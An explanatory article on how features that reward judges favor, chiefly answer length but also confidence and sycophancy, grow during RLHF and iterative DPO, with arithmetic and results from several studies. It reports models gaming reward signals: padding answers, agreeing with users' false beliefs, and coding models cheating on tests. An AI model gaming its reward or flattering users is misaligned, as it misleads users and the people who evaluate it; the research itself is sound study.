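# How features that judges favor grow in language models during reinforcement learning

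## How a judge's preference becomes a trend in a training run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and the language model is then trained on new prompts, using that prediction as the score. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model does the comparing. In both methods, the score is an imperfect proxy for the quality of the answer, which is hard to measure directly. Many judges rate a long answer above a short one with the same content, or a confident answer above a hesitant one. A model trained on scores based on these preferences tends to write longer and more confident answers, whether or not their quality improves.

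The same bonus from a judge can make one trait drift slowly while another seems to jump. Arithmetic explains much of this difference, and following it requires only a rough understanding of how training works.

### The training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the classic procedure into three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that has only learned to continue web text and train it to imitate example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of adding more questions. Second, they collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0 gives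 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. Third, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard example from the time of ChatGPT's release, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

RLAIF keeps this mathematics but takes the comparisons from a model instead of people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, points out that the target is then that model's approximation of human values, including its linguistic biases. Another variant replaces the judge with a rule, such as a unit test for code or a check of the final number in a math problem. Such a rule gives no credit for tone or layout, but it also scores nothing else except the final result.

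Researchers call the model in training the policy. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more answers to each. The policy chooses its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The judge gives each finished answer a single score. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This process often repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Because the score covers the whole answer, it doesn't distinguish a correct fact from the bullet points around it. If answers with bullet points score higher on average, bullet points become more probable.

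Most recipes penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved, multiplied by a setting called β. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to raise its score.

Several algorithms carry out the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main algorithm in early RLHF, subtracts the KL penalty from the judge's score and compares the result with a helper network's prediction. Answers that exceed the prediction become more likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of any one update. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate way of solving the KL-penalized problem, with many interacting components. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use the helper network. The policy generates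 a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its score minus the group average, usually divided by the spread of the group's scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. In each round of iterative preference optimization, the current policy writes new answers, a judge ranks them, and a DPO-style update produces the policy for the next round. A bias in the judge then acts again in every round, on answers already affected by the previous one. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many such rounds and several of these methods. A habit in a finished model could therefore have entered at any of them, and tracing it requires checkpoints, the copies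 of the policy that developers save during training.

### What researchers count

A judge-favored feature is a measurable property of answers that raises the judge's score at equal quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise. In these terms, a judge-favored feature raises the bias term. Such features are hard to identify in an ordinary run because nobody observes true quality, and a long answer, for example, may be long because it is thorough. Some experimenters therefore build a bonus of known size into the judge and observe the effect.

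The prevalence of a feature is the share of the policy's answers that show it at a given point in training. This measure suits bold text, which an answer either has or lacks. For length, researchers report average tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and for caution they may count hedge words such as "perhaps" per answer. The choice of measure affects the shape of the curve, because a share has to flatten as it nears 100%, while a token count can keep rising until it reaches the limit on answer length. In their rubric experiments, Wang and colleagues measure prevalence among high-scoring answers only, which gives a higher figure than the share among all answers whenever the feature helps an answer score high.

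The horizontal axis is usually training steps, or rounds where training proceeds in rounds. Steps are hard to compare across runs because a step with a high learning rate moves the policy further than a step with a low one. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. Two policies with the same KL divergence can still have changed in different ways.

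Onset is the step at which a feature's growth first passes a stated threshold, and researchers choose different thresholds. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of coding models that cheat on their tests, defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat. Wang, Hao and colleagues require both a wide enough gap between the biased and the clean score and a high enough prevalence. They try twelve pairs of thresholds, take the most frequent result as the onset and report the range of the others.

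Separation is the stage when the proxy reward keeps rising but a reference score stalls or falls. The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained to raise, and the reference score is a quality measure not used in training. A feature can spread for a long time while the answers also improve, so separation may come well after onset.

### The arithmetic of growth

Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model answers prompt x with y, and r(x,y) for the judge's score. The training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. For a fixed judge, one policy maximizes it exactly:

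π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so the operation is called exponential tilting. Answers that had zero probability under the starting model stay at zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the formula as an idealized form of reinforcement learning and applies it without training, by drawing 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweighting them.

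The quantity 1/β is the optimization pressure, and it has meaning only relative to the units of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

Now take any measurable property g of an answer and ask how its average changes as the pressure λ = 1/β rises. Under the tilted policy that average is the sum of π₀ · g · exp(λr) over all answers, divided by Z. Differentiating with the quotient rule leaves the average of g times r, minus the average of g times the average of r. That difference is the covariance:

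d(average of g)/dλ = Cov(g, r)

The covariance is calculated over the policy's answers at the current pressure, and it is positive when answers with more of g tend to score higher. When g is the score itself, the right-hand side is the score's variance, which is never negative. The proxy reward therefore keeps rising with pressure as long as answers differ in score. A reference score rises only while it covaries positively with the proxy, so on this account the two separate once that covariance falls to zero or below.

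A feature can grow without being rewarded directly, as long as it correlates with the score. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two scripted characters, each about half the time. "Alice" solved questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on label-A questions, rewarding only correct answers, which raised the share of replies in Alice's name to nearly 100%. Accuracy on label-B questions, which were identical except for the label, fell from 40% to zero.

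Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. Their g equals 1 if an answer agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it corrects the belief. For a yes-or-no feature with prevalence p, the covariance is p(1−p) times a gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Under weak pressure, sycophancy grows if the gap is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The factor p(1−p) limits the speed of this change, so sycophancy grows very slowly at first in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs.

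They trace the gap to the raters. If the reward model fits the raters' comparisons perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). This average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of being chosen, and the tenth, which is blatant flattery, has a 1% chance. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so light training would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

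Real reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake on some prompts and correcting it on others. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user offers a mistaken answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. As N grew, agreement became more frequent on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average and less frequent on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from. However, the agreeing and correcting replies were generated from different instructions, and the researchers concede that an encouraging style may account for part of the difference in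 scores.

The theory also yields a correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of every agreeing answer to hold agreement at its starting rate. Among all policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. Shapira and colleagues prove this but do not train a model with the correction.

### Slow drift and sudden jump

Suppose a feature is either present or absent, the judge adds a fixed bonus b to the score whenever it is present, and the feature is independent of everything else that affects the score. The tilting formula then multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(b/β), which adds b/β to its log-odds, however common the feature was at the start.

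| Gain in log-odds (b/β) | Feature that starts at 30% | Feature that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 96% | 5% |
| 6 | 99% | 29% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 75% |

Someone who reads a hundred answers at each of these stages would see the common feature rise from the start and then level off. The rare feature would probably be missing from the first sample and might well be missing from the second, then appear in a handful of answers, in more than a quarter, and finally in most. The judge gave both features the same bonus throughout, but growth in percentage points is proportional to p(1−p), which is already near its maximum at 30% and about two hundred times smaller at 0.1%. The two histories are parallel straight lines when plotted in log-odds, so this plot is a quick way to check whether an apparent jump involves any real acceleration.

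A small bonus can matter a great deal once a policy optimizes against it, even if the preference behind it is too slight to notice in any single comparison. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a hypothetical case in which stress makes a fifth of all labels lean 15 percentage points toward some pattern of response. The overall preference for the pattern rises from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly adds about 0.12 to the pattern's score. With β at 0.02, a value that Lamparth and colleagues used in a GRPO run, the gain in log-odds at the optimum is 6, enough to raise a feature's frequency from 0.1% to 29%. However, the reward model in that run may have used a different scale, and an actual run may stop far short of the optimum.

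### What the arithmetic leaves out

The tilting formula gives the end point of training at each level of pressure, but not the path over training steps. The table can be read as a timeline only if log-odds grow by a constant amount per step, an assumption known as the replicator equation. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses that equation for convenience and warns that ordinary gradient ascent on a model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, follows a different curve. With just two behaviors, log-odds under gradient ascent grow in proportion to p(1−p), so a rare feature hardly moves at first, even on the log-odds scale. Under the replicator equation, a feature at 0.1% takes about 8 times as long to reach 50% as a feature at 30%, compared with about 280 times as long under gradient ascent. A real network follows neither rule exactly, because an update on one prompt also changes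 the answers to others. But if gradient ascent is the closer approximation, rare features will stay rare for longer and then rise more sharply than the table suggests.

The wait also depends on chance in sampling, because an update can reward a feature only when some sampled answer contains it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a GRPO group of 16 answers includes the feature about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. The other groups provide no direct evidence about it. In 325 runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, Deng and colleagues found that onset varied between repeated runs of the same recipe and came earlier with larger groups. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark, so starting prevalence doesn't fully predict the wait, at least for cheating on code.

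How common a behavior is before reinforcement learning does matter, though. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a loophole during reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on data with the exploit in 1.2% of examples strongly influenced what later training produced. In two of the eight combinations of bias and task that Wang, Hao and colleagues tested, the favored behavior never became common. They suspect it was too rare for the policy to find in the time available, which fits the arithmetic, but they did not run those cases longer to check.

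The covariance also changes as the policy moves. Extra length may supply a missing step in a short answer but only pad a long one, and a judge may score the two quite differently. A trend can reverse even if the judge stays fixed. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose half of all answers have a feature and score 1, while 99% of the rest score 0 and 1% score 5. At a pressure of 0.5, the feature's prevalence rises from 50% to 60% because its average score is much higher, so a measurement early in the run would suggest that the feature will keep growing. At a pressure of 2, its prevalence drops to 3% because the few excellent answers without it now dominate.

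Features also compete with one another, although the invented case assumed they don't. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and, in some runs, subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. In the runs without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Someone who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked and missed the other two effects.

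## Answer length in PPO runs with a learned reward model

By 2023 several research groups had noticed that models wrote longer answers after RLHF, and most dismissed this as an artifact of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of PPO's improvement was just added length. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are very weak by today's standards, and trained the policies with LoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The study is still useful because it follows one feature from the preference data through the reward model to the trained policy.

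The researchers ran the whole procedure on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a model, which was given an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to produce the worse reply in each pair. The researchers ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps on each dataset, and runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement.

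Average answer length grew on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Length limits make the WebGPT and Stack figures harder to interpret. On Stack the limit was about 256 tokens, so the final average shows only that nearly every answer reached it. On WebGPT the limit was 156 tokens in training and 256 in testing, so the average test answer was much longer than any answer rewarded in training. A policy that scores well with answers cut off before they end may learn not to stop.

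### How much of the reward gain was length

The reward model's scores rose along with length, but a longer answer may score higher for reasons other than its length. To separate the effect of length from those other reasons, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers of the SFT model and the PPO model by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average score of the SFT answers from that of the PPO answers. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. This average, the non-length reward gain, measures how much scores improved among answers of similar length.

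Suppose 90% of an SFT model's answers are short and score 0, while the other 10% are long and score 1. After PPO, 10% are short and 90% are long, and each scores 0.1 more than an SFT answer of the same length. The average score rises from 0.1 to 1.0, a gain of 0.9. Answers of the same length gain only 0.1, so about 11% of the improvement is due to something other than length.

On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the non-length gain was 0.02, or 2% of the total. The figures were 0.94 and 0.25 (27%) on RLCD, and 0.89 and 0.48 (53%) on Stack. The WebGPT percentage is uncertain because few answers from the two models fell into the same buckets. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. In these runs, the non-length share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The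 shares depend on the run, but length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD both times.

Stack probably differs because its SFT model already wrote 203 tokens on average, so the policy could add only about 50 before it reached the limit. Any further gain in reward had to come from features other than length. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on such features.

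### A reward for length alone

In another set of runs the researchers discarded the reward model and scored each answer by the formula

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The score peaks at 1 when the answer reaches a target length L, and falls when the answer is shorter or longer. L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the SFT model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the panel in *AlpacaFarm* to stand in for human raters.

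The policy trained with a length-only reward did about as well as ordinary PPO, whose reward models were trained on tens of thousands of preference comparisons. The length-only policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, while ordinary PPO beat it in 58%, 63% and 58%. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so these differences are negligible.

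The simulated annotators' preference for long answers does not by itself explain the length-only policy's results, because training for length also changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues checked this by drawing eight answers per prompt from the SFT model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens. On RLCD, the longest of eight won 52% with 117 tokens, while the length-only policy won 64% with 98. The longest of eight did about as well as the trained policy only on Stack.

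The KL penalty seems to have mattered here. Without it, the length-only policy wrote much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD (167 and 163 tokens), and its win rates fell to 53% and 51%. On Stack, where answers were already near the length limit, removing the penalty made almost no difference. The researchers hypothesize that repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model and so adds a lot to the KL divergence, whereas extra description adds less. A policy that must write long answers while staying close to the SFT model would then learn to describe more. The exact tilting formula doesn't predict this, because a reward that depends only on length leaves the relative odds of two equally long answers unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, training did more than reweight the answers the model could already give.

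### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO and three to the reward model's training. They tripled the KL penalty, and in other runs they rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread. They also penalized answers longer than the SFT average by lowering their scores. Finally, they tried dropping answers more than 24 tokens above that average and replacing them with other answers from the batch.

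They also changed the preference data in three separate ways. The first balanced the pairs by length so that, for example, a preferred answer was as likely to be 20 tokens shorter than the rejected one as 20 tokens longer. The second added pairs in which the preferred answer responded to the prompt and the rejected one came from a different prompt. The third kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the total. The table gives the average length in tokens and, in brackets, the win rate against ordinary PPO.

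| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | failed to learn | failed to learn | 72 (44%) |
| Long answers omitted | 127 (48%) | failed to learn | failed to learn |
| Length-balanced data | no result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
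| Mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

None of the changes to PPO held length at its starting level. On RLCD, tripling the KL penalty didn't shorten answers compared with ordinary PPO. The policy can still lengthen its answers within whatever distance from the starting model the penalty allows. In four of the runs that acted on length directly, the reward never rose. The researchers read these failures as further evidence that the policy had little besides length to work with, although their PPO setup was also sensitive enough that an even stronger KL penalty prevented learning too.

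Balancing the preference pairs by length was the one clear exception. With balanced pairs, the Stack policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model it started from, and its answers beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Balancing had much less effect on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced pairs picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

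The direction of these results fits the covariance rule, which predicts that length grows when longer answers tend to score higher. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score across eight answers to each prompt. For the ordinary reward models it was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, and length rose on all three. Balancing lowered the correlation to −0.09 on Stack, where length fell, but only to 0.62 on RLCD, where length still rose. A separate reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short, and PPO against it didn't lengthen answers.

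The size of the correlation was a poorer guide to answer length. Adding mismatched pairs lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, yet the policy's answers ended up longer, at 112 tokens instead of 94. A correlation doesn't reflect the scale of the scores, which also matters when the KL penalty is fixed.

### How the reward model learned to prefer length

The preference labels were only mildly skewed toward long answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer would match the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Although the skew was weakest in WebGPT, the reward model trained on it gave the scores that correlated most strongly with length. That model was 61.5% accurate, not much more than the rule. A reward model built on the larger Llama 2 13B was only slightly more accurate than the 7B version, so model size didn't seem to be the main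 obstacle to accuracy.

To see how a slight preference for longer answers became a strong one, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged this difference over all passes but the first. A large positive average means the model confidently ranked the answers as labeled, and a large negative one means it confidently ranked them in the opposite order. Most pairs averaged near zero, which means the model never learned to tell the two answers apart.

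The researchers then grouped the pairs by this value and checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one in each group. That share rose almost in proportion to the value. The reward model usually favored the longer answer when it was confident, whether or not the label agreed. They conclude that the reward model learns mostly from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one.

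Their data are better evidence that reward models rely on length than that easy pairs cause this reliance. Any reward model that relies on length, for whatever reason, will be confident when the lengths of two answers differ in the expected direction. If easy pairs were the main source of the bias, training only on low-confidence pairs should have removed much of it. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn even from the harder pairs.

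Length also grew under DPO, which has no separate reward model. On the same datasets, the average rose to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### AlpacaFarm's checkpoints

Dubois and colleagues had found the same growth in answer length a few months earlier in AlpacaFarm, using different preference data and their own PPO code. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Singhal and colleagues took their simulated annotators and two of their three SFT models from AlpacaFarm. But AlpacaFarm adds human raters and reports lengths at several points in training.

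The paper's main text says that PPO raised the average answer length from 278 characters to "637 tokens", but the second unit should also be characters. The appendix gives 637.7 characters for the same kind of run, and the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens, so the average could not have been 637 tokens.

| Checkpoint | Trained on human preferences | Trained on simulated preferences |
|---|---|---|
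| SFT model | 278 characters | 278 characters |
| Step 20 | not given | 638 |
| Step 40 | 683 | not given |
| Step 80 | 624 | 863 |
| Step 200 | 496 | not given |

Most of the growth came early. A full run lasted 390 steps, and answers had more than doubled in length by step 20 with simulated preferences and by step 40 with human ones. Each step used 512 answers, so 20 steps used about 10,000. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether length climbed steadily or jumped within that stretch.

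After step 40, answers in the human-preference run became shorter, although at step 200 they were still much longer than at the start. Dubois and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Extra length may have stopped raising the reward once answers were long enough. Answers in the simulated-preference run were still getting longer at step 80, but that run also had a KL penalty ten times weaker, so the source of the preferences may not have caused the difference.

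AlpacaFarm also supports the view that the growth came mainly from the reward model rather than from something peculiar to PPO. It used the reward model trained on human preferences to pick the best of several answers from the unchanged SFT model. The chosen answers averaged 479 characters when picked from 4, 565 from 16 and 680 from 128. Selection alone could therefore produce answers as long as those of the PPO model at step 40.

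### Whether the extra words carried information

One defense of these reward models is that longer answers are often better. The SFT models were terse, and the person who asked may value more explanation. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length can be legitimate. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate. The SFT model answers "paper cups and plastic cups". The PPO model correctly picks iron and aluminum nails, then discusses the other options for most of a paragraph.

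Policies with shorter answers did as well as or better than those with longer ones, which suggests that the added length was not what made answers better. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated annotators rated the two policies about equal. On Stack, the balanced run won with 109 fewer tokens per answer. Both results are striking because the simulated annotators favor length, choosing the longer answer 64% of the time in AlpacaFarm's tests, close to the 62% for human raters.

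The RLCD results fit the reply better. The SFT answers were only 59 tokens long, and the three runs that ended with shorter answers than ordinary PPO all lost to it. But a policy with 112-token answers also lost to ordinary PPO, whose answers were 94 tokens long. A plausible reading of the three datasets is that some extra length helped very short answers, but annotators placed little value on much of what PPO added beyond that.

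Human judgments suggest a real gain but don't show what improved. People preferred the answers of AlpacaFarm's PPO model to those of Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the SFT model. But longer answers had more room for errors. Asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human preferences gave a short history of the city that included a "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was actually chancellor, and the one trained on simulated preferences added a Roman conquest that never happened. Dubois and colleagues write that they can't tell whether training improved factual accuracy. The longer answers made more claims, but neither study counted how many were true.

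### Newer reward models

Reward models' scores have since become less correlated with length, at least among answers to the same prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the correlation between length and score within each prompt. For the recent models it ranged from −0.06 to +0.13, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. Part of this gap may come from the different prompts and answers, since even the older model's correlation was only 0.17 on this test.

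When Fein and colleagues pooled answers across the prompts of a standard benchmark, the correlations were higher, at 0.27 to 0.47 for the recent models and 0.61 for the older one. A pooled correlation can be high because some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get good ones. The correlation within a prompt is more relevant to training, because algorithms such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

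Some developers may have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to grade-school math problems, had a model rewrite them at more than twice the length, and measured how often each reward model scored them above a wrong answer. The older model scored the correct answer higher 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was wordy. All four recent models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 81% to 56%. Training with these reward models would sometimes push a policy toward a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

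A modest preference for length can persist alongside this penalty on padding. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model released in 2025, to rank five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It ranked the longest answer first 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and its top-ranked answers were on average 7.5% longer than its bottom-ranked ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that length wasn't the dominant factor, which seems fair, but a policy trained against this reward model would still have some incentive to write more.

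Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model in their GRPO runs with a length penalty. Unlike most of the length penalties in the 2023 experiments, theirs didn't prevent the policy from learning. The strongest version cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 but also lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%.

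## Length that grows with every round of preference optimization

DPO also lengthened answers in experiments by Singhal and colleagues, after a single pass over a fixed set of preference pairs. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports the same effect in a production chat model, with DPO adding 110 tokens to the average answer and PPO adding 75. Iterative preference optimization repeats the training pass several times, each time on answers from the newest version of the policy. The most complete records of length across rounds date from 2024 and cover models far weaker than today's. In the most extreme of these, answers grew to four times their original length in three rounds.

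### How one round feeds the next

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model in rounds that follow these steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a large set.
2. A reward model scores both. The higher-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one.
3. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the current policy as the reference model.
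4. DPO updates the policy on all the pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

Other groups sample more answers per prompt and pair the best with the worst. In the last step, DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ( β · [ log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(r)/π_ref(r)) ] )

Here c is the chosen answer, r the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

If the judge slightly prefers longer answers, the answers in each round's pairs are longer on average than those in the previous round. The reference model also changes between rounds, so an answer that departed far from it in the first round may not depart from it at all in the second.

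The tilting formula shows the size of this effect in an ideal case. Each round that reaches its optimum applies the formula again, with the previous round's result as the starting point. After T rounds,

π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(T · r(x,y)/β)

Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore exert as much pressure as one round at β = 0.033. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it ends up from the original model. If a fixed bonus raises the share of answers with a feature from 30% to 76% in the first round, it raises that share to 96% in the second. Real rounds don't follow this pattern exactly, partly because the labels record only which answer won, so a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one.

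### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy as its own judge. They fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading to produce M1. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. They then paired the answer with the highest average grade with the one with the lowest. They trained M1 with DPO on 3,964 such pairs to produce M2, then trained M2 on 6,942 pairs built from answers it had written and graded itself to produce M3.

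On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. The second round of DPO added more than twice as many characters as the first, but it also used nearly twice as many pairs, so compounding may not explain the acceleration.

The grading instructions didn't include length as a criterion. An answer could earn the fifth point only if it was "without extraneous information", although the fourth was for addressing the question "directly and comprehensively". The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs for M1 to 81.7% for M3, but that test used human-written answers, so it doesn't measure how well the model judged its own, much longer ones.

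AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.9% of these comparisons, M2 15.4% and M3 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and favored the later versions more strongly. But M3 scored lower than M1 on grade-school math (57.7% against 60.3%) and on a set of science questions (53.1% against 57.5%). Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement in win rate and that they haven't ruled out reward hacking.

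### Length-controlled win rates

GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers too, so a win rate on AlpacaEval mixes quality with length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the log-odds that a model beats the baseline are the sum of three terms:

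log-odds = model term + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + prompt term

Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length helped this model. Because tanh flattens out, each additional stretch of text counts for less. The prompt term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. Setting Δ to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

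The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

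The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters. The correction usually raises the rates of models that write less and lowers the rates of models that write more, so a raw rate well above the controlled one suggests that length helped. The correction probably works less well when nearly all of a model's answers are far longer than the baseline's, because the length term is then almost the same for every prompt and the regression can hardly separate it from the model term.

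### Three rounds without a length penalty

Liu and colleagues saw such an extreme case when they trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a much larger reward model, Starling-RM-34B, as the judge. The first round used existing answers from a public dataset, and later rounds used the policy's own answers. In one version, they added a length penalty from the second round on.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
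|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | about 2,060 | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

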